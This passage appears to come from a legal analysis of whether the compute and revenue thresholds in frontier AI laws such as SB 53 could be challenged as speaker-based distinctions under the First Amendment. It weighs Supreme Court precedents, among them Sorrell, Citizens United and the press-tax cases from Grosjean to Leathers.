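A company that challenged a coverage definition as a speaker-based distinction would rely mainly on two Supreme Court decisions, both written by Justice Anthony Kennedy. *Sorrell* struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using prescription records in their marketing, and *Citizens United* struck down a federal ban on corporate election spending.

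Sorrell and Citizens United both contain sweeping statements about laws that favor some speakers over others. Lawyers can read those statements to require heightened scrutiny for any law that burdens some speakers and spares others, or only for laws whose speaker-based distinctions stand in for distinctions between topics or viewpoints. A size threshold separates speakers without mentioning anything they say, so it is much safer on the narrower reading.

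### Vermont's law on drug marketing

Drug companies send sales representatives, called detailers, to doctors' offices with samples and medical studies. Because these visits are expensive, companies use them mostly to promote brand-name drugs that are still under patent. A detailer sells more if she knows what a doctor prescribes, and pharmacies have that information because every prescription identifies the doctor who wrote it. Many pharmacies sold their records to data-mining firms, which compiled reports on doctors' prescribing habits and leased the reports to drug manufacturers.

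A 2007 Vermont law restricted this trade in three ways, as Kennedy described in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies and insurers could not sell records that identified the doctor or let anyone use them for marketing, and manufacturers and their marketers could not use them for marketing.

The law still let others use the prescribing records for health care research, for checking compliance with insurers' preferred drug lists, for educational messages to patients about treatment options, and for law enforcement. The same Act also funded a program to teach doctors about cost-effective prescribing, including brand-name drugs whose patents had expired or soon would. Such efforts are sometimes called counter-detailing, and counter-detailers in Pennsylvania used data from the state to choose which doctors to visit. In principle, then, a drug company and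 a state-backed educator could both want to talk to the same doctor about the same prescription, but only the educator could look up what the doctor usually prescribed.

Vermont's legislature also gave its reasons in formal findings. It wrote that the goals of drug marketing "are often in conflict with the goals of the state" and that the marketplace for ideas about medicines was frequently one-sided because brand-name companies paid for expensive campaigns. It also found that doctors were making decisions based on "incomplete and biased information". Other findings concerned the cost of health care and visits that some doctors experienced as harassment.

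Three data-mining firms and an association of brand-name manufacturers sued, lost at trial and won on appeal. Another federal appeals court had upheld similar laws in New Hampshire and Maine, treating the records as a commodity with no more First Amendment protection than "beef jerky". The Supreme Court ruled against Vermont, 6 to 3.

Kennedy called the law content-based because it disfavored marketing, which is speech with a particular content, and speaker-based because it disfavored pharmaceutical manufacturers. The two descriptions overlapped almost entirely, because the trial court had found that manufacturers were essentially the data miners' only paying customers and that their detailers promoted only brand-name drugs. In practice, the rule against marketing with the data kept one industry from using it to deliver one message. The legislature's findings made the law's purpose clear,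 and Kennedy concluded that Vermont had discriminated by viewpoint as well as by content.

Vermont argued that this was ordinary commercial regulation. Kennedy agreed that rules about commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. For example, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. But he thought Vermont had aimed at the speech itself. He did not decide whether the records were speech, although he saw a strong argument that they were. He wrote that even if they were only a commodity, denying them to certain speakers because of what those speakers wanted to say would be like forbidding trade magazines to buy ink.

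One of his hypotheticals could help a company that suspects a legislature of writing a neutral-looking rule to target that company. In it, a government learns that a demonstration is coming and passes a law requiring two years' notice for parade permits. The law mentions no topic or group, but it would be unconstitutional because its purpose is to suppress speech and its burden is unjustified. Most challengers would have difficulty proving such a purpose, but Vermont's legislature had stated its purpose in the findings it enacted with its law.

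### What *Sorrell* left open

Kennedy wrote repeatedly that the law required "heightened" scrutiny but did not say whether he meant intermediate or strict. He explained that he did not have to choose, because Vermont would lose under either. He applied roughly the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech.

Vermont's privacy argument failed because the law let pharmacies share the records with nearly anyone except marketers, and its harassment argument failed because doctors could refuse to see drug sales representatives. Vermont also argued that targeted marketing led doctors to prescribe expensive new drugs. Kennedy answered that marketing changes prescriptions only when doctors find it persuasive, and that a state may not restrict truthful speech on the ground that it persuades. He added that a privacy law allowing disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances would have been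 "quite a different case".

That remark suggests that Vermont's problem was mainly where it drew the line, rather than that it drew one. A state that wanted to protect doctors' privacy would have had little reason to let so many other people see the records.

In an article on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* for the Cato Institute's annual review of the Court, the chief counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting the companies, criticized the opinion's vagueness about scrutiny. For a size threshold, though, it matters more that Kennedy never decided how to treat a law that was speaker-based but not content-based. Whenever he explained why Vermont's law needed closer review, he relied on both features together or on the state's hostility to the marketers' message. A challenger who quotes *Sorrell* to argue that speaker-based burdens are suspect on their own is therefore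 extending the decision.

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent, which Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan joined, explains why such an extension would be a large step. Breyer wrote that neither a content-based nor a speaker-based label had ever before justified greater scrutiny of regulation that affects commercial speech. Nearly every regulatory rule is speaker-based because it applies to the firms that the agency regulates. An energy regulator might make manufacturers of home appliances publicize ways to save electricity while exempting makers of industrial equipment. A trade regulator might require a cosmetics company to back up a claim that its product has "cleansing grains that scrub away dirt and excess oil", while critics of cosmetics can make claims without testing them. Antitrust law limits some truthful speech by monopolists but not by their smaller rivals.

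Breyer feared a return to the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when judges routinely struck down economic regulation they thought unwise. In a brief reply, Kennedy suggested that governments might defend the rules on Breyer's list as protections against false or misleading speech, a justification Vermont had never offered. He also accepted that a state may regulate price advertising in one industry and not in others if it believes the risk of fraud is greater there. Many speaker-based rules could survive review on these grounds, but that doesn't explain why a court should have to review them closely in the first place, which was Breyer's complaint.

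Breyer also disputed the facts. He found no evidence that counter-detailers in Vermont used prescriber data, and the state's own education program did not use it. If he was right, the unequal treatment that troubled the majority had little practical effect. The majority relied on the law's structure and stated purpose, so a future challenger might not have to prove that a favored rival actually benefited.

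### Corporate identity and wealth in *Citizens United*

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), decided a year earlier, involved political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton, who was then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. It wanted to advertise the film and offer it on demand through cable television during the 2008 primaries.

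Federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds to call expressly for a candidate's election or defeat, or to pay for broadcast, cable or satellite communications that named a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Violations could be crimes. A corporation could set up a separate political action committee (PAC) to raise and spend money from individuals, but the PAC had to appoint a treasurer, keep records on donors and file detailed reports. Fewer than 2,000 of the country's millions of corporations had a PAC. The Court held that the law was still a ban because allowing a PAC to speak did not allow the corporation itself to speak.

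Kennedy applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened political speech. The Court struck it down by 5 votes to 4 and overruled *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), which had allowed a state to restrict corporate election spending.

The passage on speaker identity contains two ideas. The first is a suspicion that restrictions based on who is speaking are "all too often simply a means to control content". A legislature that dislikes an argument may find it easier to silence the people who usually make it. This idea fits the narrow reading because it treats the speaker's identity as evidence of an attempt to control content.

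The other idea does not depend on any effect on content. Kennedy wrote that government "may commit a constitutional wrong when by law it identifies certain preferred speakers". He reasoned that giving the right to speak to some people and taking it from others denies the second group a chance to earn respect for its voice, and denies the public a chance to decide for itself who is worth hearing. This passage is the best textual support for the broad reading. But the word "may" is tentative, and a few lines later Kennedy stated his conclusion only for restrictions on disfavored speakers "in the context of political speech".

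Justice Kennedy also had to explain earlier cases in which the Court had let government restrict the speech of students, prisoners, soldiers and civil servants. He said these restrictions let public institutions do their jobs, whereas corporate election spending did not interfere with any government function.

Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, called the majority's claim that the First Amendment bars distinctions based on a speaker's identity a "glittering generality". He argued that the law draws such distinctions all the time, and that if identity never mattered, the wartime propaganda "Tokyo Rose" broadcast to American troops would have deserved the same protection as speech by Allied commanders.

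Foreign speakers are hard to fit within the *Citizens United* majority's principle, because a foreigner's campaign advertisement doesn't interfere with running a school or an army. The majority left open whether government could limit foreign influence on elections. In 2012 the Court affirmed, without an opinion, a ruling in *Bluman v. FEC* that upheld a federal ban on campaign contributions and express election advocacy by foreign citizens living temporarily in the United States. The lower court had assumed that strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, applied. A law that singles out speakers purely by identity can therefore survive that test, but *Bluman* doesn't settle which test should apply to such laws.

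The part of *Citizens United* about wealth looks most threatening to a revenue threshold. *Austin* had allowed states to act against the distorting effects of "immense aggregations of wealth" that businesses accumulate with the help of the corporate form. Kennedy rejected this. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) had already held that government may not restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. Kennedy called the rule against limiting political speech because of the speaker's wealth "a necessary consequence" of the rule against suppressing it because of the speaker's identity.

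Kennedy also argued that every speaker, including a newspaper, pays for its speech with money from the economic marketplace. If wealth justified a ban, Congress could silence the largest media companies, which are very rich. Congress had exempted media corporations, and Kennedy took this as a sign that it did not really accept its own theory. Under the law, a conglomerate that owned a television station could comment on an election, but a company with identical interests and no station could not.

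The law was also badly matched to its supposed target. Most of the 5.8 million for-profit corporations that filed tax returns were small, and more than three-quarters of those paying corporate income tax took in less than $1 million a year. Kennedy remarked that the ban was "not even aimed at amassed wealth". A ban limited to corporations with, say, $500 million in revenue would have fitted the theory better, but it would still have restricted political speech because the speaker was rich, which Kennedy ruled out.

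This does not mean that revenue is always a forbidden criterion. In *Austin*, the state wanted less speech from rich corporations because it feared they would be heard too much. A legislature may instead use revenue to identify companies that can afford to comply with a rule, or whose products reach enough people to matter, without wanting those companies to speak less. *Citizens United* does not directly address that use of revenue. How convincing this explanation is for the frontier laws depends on their text and history.

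The same decision upheld a disclosure rule with a dollar threshold. Anyone who spent more than $10,000 in a year on the television and radio communications described above had to file a disclosure statement with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Eight justices upheld the requirement as it applied to Citizens United. They asked whether it was substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest, rather than applying strict scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on this point because he thought exposing donors would invite retaliation against them.

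Nobody in the case argued that the $10,000 threshold discriminated between larger and smaller speakers, so the holding is weak evidence that such thresholds are valid. Still, if the Court had adopted a rule that every distinction between speakers is suspect, it would probably have mentioned the problem when it upheld, in the same opinion, a duty that fell on only some speakers. The level of scrutiny seems to have depended more on the type of duty than on whether the law distinguished between speakers.

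### When spending money triggers the rule

Two other election cases concern laws triggered when someone spent a certain amount. They are the closest the Court has come to condemning a monetary threshold on speech.

*Davis v. Federal Election Commission* (2008) was about the so-called Millionaire's Amendment, which applied when a candidate for the House of Representatives spent heavily from his own pocket. The law used a formula that compared the candidates' personal spending and took some account of other fundraising. If the result passed $350,000, the self-funded candidate remained under the normal limits, but his opponent could accept $6,900 from each donor instead of the usual $2,300. The opponent's party could also spend unlimited sums coordinated with him.

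Jack Davis, a Democrat from western New York, spent $1.2 million on his 2004 campaign, mostly his own money, and $2.3 million in 2006. His 2006 opponent never used the higher contribution limits, but the Court let Davis sue because he faced a real threat that the opponent would use them.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, objected that the law gave Davis's opponent an advantage because Davis had spent money on his own political speech. Alito called this an "unprecedented penalty" and wrote that Davis would have had no constitutional complaint if Congress had raised the contribution limits for everyone. He rejected the government's interest in evening out the candidates' resources, which the Court had never recognized as legitimate. He also found that the law did nothing to prevent corruption, because a candidate's use of his own money poses little risk of bribery.

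The Millionaire's Amendment also imposed disclosure duties only on self-funded candidates. They had to declare in advance how much they meant to spend above $350,000, report within 24 hours of passing that amount, and report again for each further $10,000. The Court struck down these duties along with the unequal limits. Compelled disclosure has to serve an interest serious enough to justify it, and these duties existed only to implement the invalid limits.

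In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club's Freedom Club PAC v. Bennett* (2011), decided four days after *Sorrell*, the Court extended *Davis* to public campaign funding. Arizona gave an initial grant to candidates who agreed to restrictions on their fundraising and spending. If a privately funded opponent and the independent groups supporting that opponent together spent more than the grant, the state gave the publicly funded candidate roughly a dollar for each extra dollar they spent. The total could reach $64,437, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case.

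So a candidate who paid for another mailing could cause the state to pay for his opponent's reply. The Court held, 5 to 4, that this substantially burdened political speech without a compelling interest to justify it. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the state silenced nobody and only paid for more speech. The majority answered that a speaker should not have to trigger a subsidy for his opponent in order to speak.

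The laws in *Davis* and *Arizona Free Enterprise Club* did not prefer a topic or a viewpoint, since a self-funded candidate could hold any political views. The cases therefore count against the view that unequal rules for speakers deserve close review only if they hide a preference about content.

But the two cases don't support the broad reading very well either, because the Court objected to more than the unequal treatment. In both cases, spending on speech triggered the disadvantage, so a candidate could avoid it only by speaking less. A company can cross a threshold based on total sales without saying any more about politics, and it can't get back below the threshold by publishing fewer opinions. A threshold based on how much a company spends on training AI models would resemble the one in *Davis* only if training is itself expression, which courts have not settled.

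The candidates in both cases also had direct opponents, and every advantage the law gave one candidate harmed the other. AI developers compete too, but requiring a large developer to make disclosures doesn't fund a small developer's reply. These decisions are most useful to a challenger who can show that the legislature wanted to weaken large companies' speech so that others would be heard. Leveling the playing field is a respectable goal in antitrust law, but a law that burdens political speech is very unlikely to survive if the state justifies it that way.

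### The narrow reading in *Reed* and *TikTok*

The Court next discussed speaker-based distinctions in some detail in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), where it tied them back to content. An Arizona town had different rules for political signs, "ideological" signs, and signs directing people to events such as church services. The event signs had to be smaller and could stay up for only a few hours. A lower court had held the rules content-neutral partly because it thought they depended on who was speaking and whether an event was taking place.

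Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, rejected that reasoning. He found that the rules were not speaker-based, because a local business that put up directions to the church's service would have faced the same limits as the church. He added that even a speaker-based rule isn't automatically content-neutral. He quoted *Citizens United* on the use of speaker identity to control content, but paired it with a more limited rule from *Turner Broadcasting*, under which laws that favor some speakers get strict scrutiny when the legislature's speaker preference "reflects a content preference".

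Thomas wrote that a law limiting what newspapers could print would not escape strict scrutiny by applying only to newspapers, and that a content-based law restricting the political speech of all corporations would not become neutral by singling out corporations. The second example is close to the law in *Citizens United*, so the result in that case can be explained without a separate rule against speaker discrimination. The federal ban covered speech about candidates near elections, and strict scrutiny would have applied to it whoever the speakers were.

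Thomas was warning lower courts not to treat a speaker-based label as an excuse for content discrimination. He did not say that the label is enough to condemn a law. An unsigned student note in the Harvard Law Review, *Content Neutrality for Kids*, reads the cases similarly, treating *Sorrell*'s phrase about burdening "disfavored speech by disfavored speakers" as a description of one kind of content-based law.

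The Court went a step further in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a US ban. The statute named TikTok, which is about as plain as a speaker-based distinction can be. If the broad reading meant that every such law gets strict scrutiny, this statute should have received it.

In the TikTok case, the justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. According to the Congressional Research Service, they found the law neutral on its face because it depended on a foreign adversary's control of the platform. They accepted that TikTok had special characteristics that justified treating it differently, and they did not think Congress was using the company as a subtle way to favor some content over other content. They also warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. The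 national-security setting also makes the case an unusual basis for generalizing.

*Content Neutrality for Kids* highlights another part of the reasoning, which is that TikTok could not comply with the law by changing what it said. Many of these cases differ on this point. A drug company in Vermont could have escaped the law's restrictions by giving up marketing, and a corporation before *Citizens United* could have escaped the ban by not mentioning candidates. TikTok could have replaced every video on the platform and still faced the same choice between sale and ban. Asking whether a speaker could avoid a law by changing its speech is a good first check on whether a speaker-based distinction depends on content, but it isn't a complete test, since a legislature might also punish a company for what it has already said.

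Under the narrow reading, drawing a line between speakers does not add to the scrutiny a law would otherwise get. That doesn't guarantee a state the rational-basis test. When the Court says that a speaker-based distinction does not require "heightened" scrutiny, it may still apply intermediate scrutiny, as it did in the TikTok case, because the law burdens speech in some other way.

### Which reading fits better?

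The scholar most associated with the broad reading is Michael Kagan, a law professor (not Justice Kagan). In *Speaker Discrimination*, he argues that *Citizens United* gave free-speech law a new basic principle, separate from the familiar arguments over corporate personhood and money in politics. Before 2010, the Court had organized its free-speech rulings mainly around the content of speech and where it happens. In *Citizens United*, it clearly said for the first time that discriminating by the speaker's identity itself offends the First Amendment. Kagan acknowledges that earlier cases had hinted at this idea, and he thinks it could clarify several confused areas of the law.

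Kagan's main example is student speech. Schools may restrict what students say in class, but it is less clear when they may punish off-campus speech. If government generally may not discriminate by identity, then someone should not lose rights off campus because she is a student. The Supreme Court later protected a cheerleader's off-campus Snapchat post in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), a result that Kagan's principle would support. But the Court relied on the limits of a school's authority outside school, not on a rule against speaker discrimination. Courts have quoted the principle more than they have based decisions on it.

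Lakier's *Imagining an Antisubordinating First Amendment* (2018) helps explain why the idea appeals to judges anyway. She argues that the Court has adopted a highly formal conception of equality among speakers. The First Amendment has long implied a right to speak on equal terms with others, and on a formal view, a law that distinguishes between speakers looks unequal whether those it disfavors are weak or powerful. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can then claim the same protection from unequal treatment as a pamphleteer. Lakier criticizes this tendency, but a challenger to a frontier AI law could use her description as an argument.

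Older cases are more accepting of distinctions among speakers. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), a dispute over a state sales tax on cable television, the Court said a differential burden on speakers is "insufficient by itself" to raise First Amendment concerns. The Library of Congress's *Constitution Annotated* cites *Leathers* alongside *Citizens United* and concludes that laws distinguishing among speakers are not necessarily content-based or presumptively unconstitutional. Kennedy, who had joined the majority in *Leathers*, did not overrule it in his opinions in *Sorrell* and *Citizens United*.

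The narrow reading fits the results better. *Sorrell* involved explicit hostility to a message, *Citizens United* involved a ban on speech about candidates, and *Davis* and *Arizona Free Enterprise Club* involved penalties for political spending. In each case, the Court had a reason for close review besides the law's different treatment of speakers. The broad reading makes the TikTok decision hard to explain and would subject nearly everything on Breyer's list to close review. Its main support is Kennedy's sentence about a constitutional wrong "quite apart" from content, which five justices signed. A court could apply that sentence to a new kind of law without overruling anything.

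### A curiously narrow disclosure duty

*NIFLA v. Becerra* is probably the most useful of these precedents for someone challenging a disclosure law, though it fits neither reading neatly. California required notices from centers that served pregnant women, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to say they were not licensed medical facilities.

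The notice for unlicensed centers stated a plain fact about the business, which *Zauderer* arguably allows a state to require. Justice Thomas, writing for a 5-to-4 majority, concluded that the notice failed even *Zauderer*'s lenient test, so he did not decide whether that test applied. California had shown only a hypothetical risk that women did not know the centers were unlicensed. The requirement was also burdensome, because a billboard saying "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

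Thomas then objected to how the law defined the facilities it covered. The duty applied to a "curiously narrow subset of speakers", those mainly providing pregnancy-related services. An unlicensed center that offered pregnancy tests had to post the notice, but one across the street that offered nonprescription contraceptives did not, although visitors were just as likely to think the second center was licensed. Thomas quoted *Citizens United* on distinguishing among speakers and *Sorrell* on the danger that a state will leave alone the speakers who agree with it.

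He did not hold that the definition triggered strict scrutiny. The odd line it drew was one of several reasons the notice failed a test that the Court assumed, for the sake of argument, applied. On the broad reading, this shows how suspicious the Court is of any speaker-based duty. The narrow reading explains it at least as well, because the line fell on centers with a known position on abortion. Kennedy's concurrence, joined by three other members of the majority, also found viewpoint discrimination apparent in the rule for licensed clinics.

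Whichever explanation is right, *NIFLA* lets a challenger use a speaker-based distinction without first winning the argument over which level of scrutiny applies. Thomas compared a covered center with an exempt one across the street and asked whether the exempt one was any less likely to cause the problem California said it was solving, and California had no good answer. A state defending a size threshold would have to answer the same question about developers just below it, even if the court applied *Zauderer*.

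## When is the regulated group so small that courts suspect targeting?

A company challenging the frontier thresholds would struggle to prove that a legislature disliked the company's speech. The Supreme Court did not require that proof in several cases about taxes on newspapers and magazines, and it struck the taxes down partly because so few publishers had to pay them. These cases are the strongest precedents against a threshold that only the largest speakers cross.

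### Louisiana's tax on large newspapers

In 1934 Louisiana imposed a 2% tax on the advertising revenue of any newspaper or magazine with a circulation above 20,000 copies a week. Nine companies, publishing thirteen newspapers, had to pay. Four competing dailies with circulations slightly below 20,000 owed nothing, nor did the state's 120 weeklies owe anything.

All but one of the large papers opposed Senator Huey Long, the state's most powerful politician. Long and the governor sent every state legislator a circular that complained of "lying newspapers" and called the measure "a tax on lying". Many of the smaller papers that escaped the tax supported Long, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Grosjean v. American Press Co., Inc*.

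The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the tax in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936). Justice George Sutherland did not mention Long in his opinion for the Court and relied on older history. In 1712 Parliament had taxed newspapers and advertisements to suppress criticism of the Crown, and opponents called such measures "taxes on knowledge". Sutherland thought Louisiana's tax was similar and called it "a deliberate and calculated device" to limit the circulation of information. He also found the form of the tax suspicious, because liability depended on a paper's circulation and not on how much advertising it printed. A paper with a circulation of 19,900 would have owed 2% of all its advertising revenue once it gained a few hundred readers, so it had a reason to stay small.

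Judges and scholars later disagreed about whether Louisiana lost because of its motives or because of the tax's design. If motive was decisive, *Grosjean* would do little to help challenge a frontier AI law unless the challenger found evidence of motive like Long's circular.

### Fourteen of Minnesota's 388 newspapers

The Court answered that question in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota exempted newspapers from its general sales tax, but in 1971 it began charging publishers a 4% "use tax" on their paper and ink. States normally have use taxes so that residents can't avoid the sales tax by shopping in other states. Minnesota's applied wherever a publisher bought its paper and ink, and no other business in the state paid such a tax on the materials for goods it would sell at retail. From 1974, the state exempted the first $100,000 of paper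 and ink that a publication used each year.

After that change, only 11 publishers owed any tax in 1974. They produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers. One of them, the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company, paid $608,634 of the $893,355 the state collected, or about 68%. Only one other publisher paid more than $100,000, and six paid less than $8,000 each.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, found no evidence that Minnesota's legislators wanted to censor anyone. She wrote that a law can violate the First Amendment without any such intent and gave two separate reasons why this one did.

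One problem was that Minnesota had created a special tax for the press. When a legislature taxes everybody, opposition from voters helps keep the tax bearable. Hardly anyone outside the newspaper business will fight a tax that only newspapers pay, so legislators can threaten a higher rate to discourage criticism. O'Connor therefore required Minnesota to show a compelling interest that it could not achieve without treating the press specially. The state wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses generally.

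Minnesota argued that its tax favored publishers. In dissent, Justice William Rehnquist calculated that the ordinary sales tax would have cost the Star and Tribune almost $3.7 million over two years, roughly three times what it paid in use tax. O'Connor refused to decide the case on such comparisons because she thought judges were poorly equipped to make them, and she feared that a state that had singled out the press for mild treatment could later treat it more harshly. If a court considered AI developers part of the press, showing that a state's transparency rules cost little to follow might therefore do little to help the state defend them.

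O'Connor also objected to the $100,000 exemption. Minnesota argued that large papers imposed more social costs than small ones and could better afford the tax. She doubted that the state believed this, because it had no comparable exemption for small businesses outside the press. With so few publishers paying, she wrote, the tax began to resemble "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers" more than an attempt to help struggling ones. She concluded that the potential for abuse was so great that no interest Minnesota had suggested could justify the scheme. Eight of the nine justices joined this part of the opinion, and Justice Byron White would have decided the case on the exemption alone.

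The obvious defense of a $500 million revenue threshold is that large companies can afford compliance staff and their products reach more people. Minnesota defended its exemption in much the same way, and a state would have to make the argument more convincingly than Minnesota did. It could begin by listing the other industries in which it exempts small firms.

O'Connor allowed for that in a footnote about *Mabee v. White Plains Publishing Co.* (1946), in which the Court upheld an exemption from the federal wage and hours law for small weekly and semiweekly newspapers. Congress had exempted them to treat them more like other small-town businesses. But the wage and hours law covered businesses of all kinds, while the frontier laws cover only AI developers.

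### Exemptions by subject in Arkansas

*Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987) also involved a tax that very few publishers paid, but the exemptions depended on the type of publication rather than its size. Arkansas had a general 4% sales tax that exempted newspapers and any "religious, professional, trade and sports" journal printed and published in the state and sold by subscription. The *Arkansas Times*, a general-interest monthly with a circulation of about 28,000, did not qualify, although it ran articles on religion and sports. Its publisher said it was the only publication in Arkansas that paid the tax and the state said three did, but the Supreme Court thought the difference did not matter.

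Justice Thurgood Marshall's majority opinion objected to the small number of taxpayers, as O'Connor had in the Minnesota case. He found the Arkansas scheme more disturbing because officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it owed tax. Applying strict scrutiny, he rejected the state's claim that it wanted to help "fledgling" publishers. The most profitable sports magazine in Arkansas would have paid nothing, while a struggling general-interest magazine had to pay.

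A size threshold would have served Arkansas's stated purpose much better, and officials could have enforced it without reading the magazines. SB 53 avoids the same two defects, since a regulator can apply its compute and revenue thresholds without looking at a model's output. But that isn't enough to make a threshold safe, because Minnesota's exemption also depended only on quantity.

Arkansas also argued that the magazine had no right to sue, because the proper remedy for invalid exemptions was to tax the other journals, and the *Arkansas Times* would still owe its tax. Marshall replied that this would protect underinclusive laws from ever being challenged. A large AI developer could cite this ruling if a state argued that the developer had no right to challenge duties its smaller competitors escape.

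Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Rehnquist. He considered a tax exemption a kind of subsidy and thought it implausible that a 4% sales tax could deter anyone from publishing a magazine. He also warned that the majority's reasoning would threaten ordinary subsidies, such as cheap postage for certain nonprofit groups.

### The test in *Leathers v. Medlock*

Four years later, the Court moved partway toward the dissenters' position. In 1987 Arkansas had extended its sales tax to cable television but still exempted newspapers and magazines. It did not tax satellite television until 1989, although the state's highest court considered cable and satellite service substantially the same. Cable operators argued that the First Amendment forbids a state to favor some media over others.

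In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2. O'Connor again wrote the opinion, which Rehnquist and Scalia joined. She concluded that taxing speakers unequally raises a First Amendment problem only if the tax "is directed at, or presents the danger of suppressing, particular ideas".

O'Connor described several ways a tax could meet that test. It could single out the press, which serves as a check on government. It could depend on the content of the taxpayers' speech. The legislature could have meant the tax to interfere with speech, or structured it in a way that raises that suspicion. The tax could also target a small group of speakers, which risks "affecting only a limited range of views". She compared that danger to that of content-based regulation, since either can distort public debate.

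The press-tax cases fit with the narrow reading of *Sorrell* and *Citizens United*, under which a speaker-based distinction is suspect only if it stands in for a preference about content, because a very small group can itself be evidence of that danger. A challenger who relies on *Minneapolis Star* does not have to show that the regulated speakers share an opinion, and nobody in that case showed that the taxed papers did.

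The Supreme Court upheld the Arkansas tax because it covered nearly all kinds of goods and many services, from electricity to hotel rooms, and reached about 100 cable systems. The Court also saw no evidence that the messages in cable programs differed systematically from those in newspapers, magazines or satellite services.

Marshall, now in dissent, complained that the majority never identified the "magic number" between three and one hundred at which a group becomes large enough to tax separately. He also thought the majority should have counted the operators in each community, because most communities had only one and the tax might therefore put just one speaker in a town at a disadvantage. The Court has not given a number since, although *Grosjean* suggests that thirteen newspapers are too few, and *Minneapolis Star* suggests the same of eleven publishers with fourteen newspapers between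 them.

### A rule that applied to Rupert Murdoch

A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning outside taxation, in a broadcasting case. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not let anyone own a television station and a daily newspaper in the same community, but it granted temporary waivers. Rupert Murdoch's company, News America, had waivers for New York, where it owned the *Post*, and for Boston, where it owned the *Herald*. In December 1987, when News America held the only such waivers, Congress added a clause to a 471-page spending law that forbade the FCC to extend "current grants of temporary waivers".

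The Los Angeles Times' *Court Voids Bill Singling Out Murdoch* reported that Murdoch said Congress was trying to silence the *Herald*'s criticism of Senator Edward Kennedy. Kennedy had urged the bill's sponsor to act. In a Senate debate after the law passed, another senator whom Murdoch's papers had criticized called Murdoch probably the country's "No. 1 dirt bag" among media owners.

In *News America Publishing, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Stephen Williams (1988) struck down the clause without deciding what had motivated Congress. He wrote that it hit Murdoch "with the precision of a laser beam". The clause was worded generally, but it could never apply to anyone else because it covered only waivers that existed on the day the law passed.

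Williams held that such a law needs more than the minimal justification courts usually accept for economic regulation, even in broadcasting, where speakers have less First Amendment protection. He did not decide between intermediate and strict scrutiny. The FCC's lawyers said Congress wanted to stop temporary waivers from becoming permanent. Williams replied that the clause left out almost everyone to whom that concern applied. If Murdoch had sold his Boston station to the *Boston Globe*, for example, the *Globe* could have asked for a new waiver and then an extension. Legislatures may usually tackle a problem one step at a time, but Williams did not accept that justification for a law that burdened a single publisher.

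Judge Spottswood Robinson dissented. He pointed out that nobody else was seeking a waiver, so any other company's extension was a long way off and Congress could deal with the immediate problem first. He argued that a law is not automatically unconstitutional because it affects one company. Defenders of the frontier laws could use this argument, although it did not prevail in this case.

### How the frontier developers compare

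The law firm Akerman estimates that "perhaps a dozen companies" meet both frontier thresholds, which is uncomfortably close to the size of the regulated groups in the cases the states lost.

| Case or law | What determined coverage | Who was covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grosjean* (1936) | Circulation above 20,000 a week | 9 publishers of 13 newspapers | Struck down |
| *Minneapolis Star* (1983) | More than $100,000 of paper and ink a year | 11 publishers of 14 newspapers in 1974 | Struck down |
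| *Arkansas Writers' Project* (1987) | A magazine's subject matter | 1 to 3 magazines | Struck down |
| *News America* (1988) | Holding a waiver on one date | 1 owner | Struck down |
| *Leathers* (1991) | Providing cable television | About 100 cable systems | Upheld |
| Frontier laws, heavier duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Perhaps a dozen developers | No ruling |

A state could object that the number means little without knowing how many companies are in the whole field. A dozen is a tiny share of everyone who builds AI models, much like Minnesota's 14 newspapers out of 388, but it may be most of those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. If the court used the 10^26 group as the field, the laws would look more like the cable tax, which fell on every cable system in Arkansas. The case could depend on which comparison the court found more natural, and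 the opinions contain no rule for choosing.

The frontier laws are easy to distinguish from the clause that covered only Murdoch. They apply to any developer that trains a large enough model and earns enough revenue, and a developer whose revenue falls below $500 million leaves the upper tier the following year. But the Minnesota and Louisiana taxes could also reach additional publishers. The Supreme Court struck down the Minnesota tax even though two more publishers owed it in 1975 than in 1974.

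SB 53 also bears an awkward resemblance to Minnesota's ink tax because both legislatures narrowed whom their laws covered. Minnesota taxed every publisher's ink before it exempted the first $100,000. California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents' concerns. Both legislatures may have wanted to spare smaller companies, but the *Minneapolis Star* majority did not consider whether the exemption was well meant.

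### "Those cases were about taxes"

A state's simplest reply is that the frontier laws are not taxes. Sutherland based his opinion in *Grosjean* largely on Britain's history of using taxes to suppress criticism in newspapers, and O'Connor cited evidence that special taxes on the press would have troubled the framers of the First Amendment. A state that only wants money can also raise it by taxing everyone, but it can get safety plans for frontier models only from the developers of those models.

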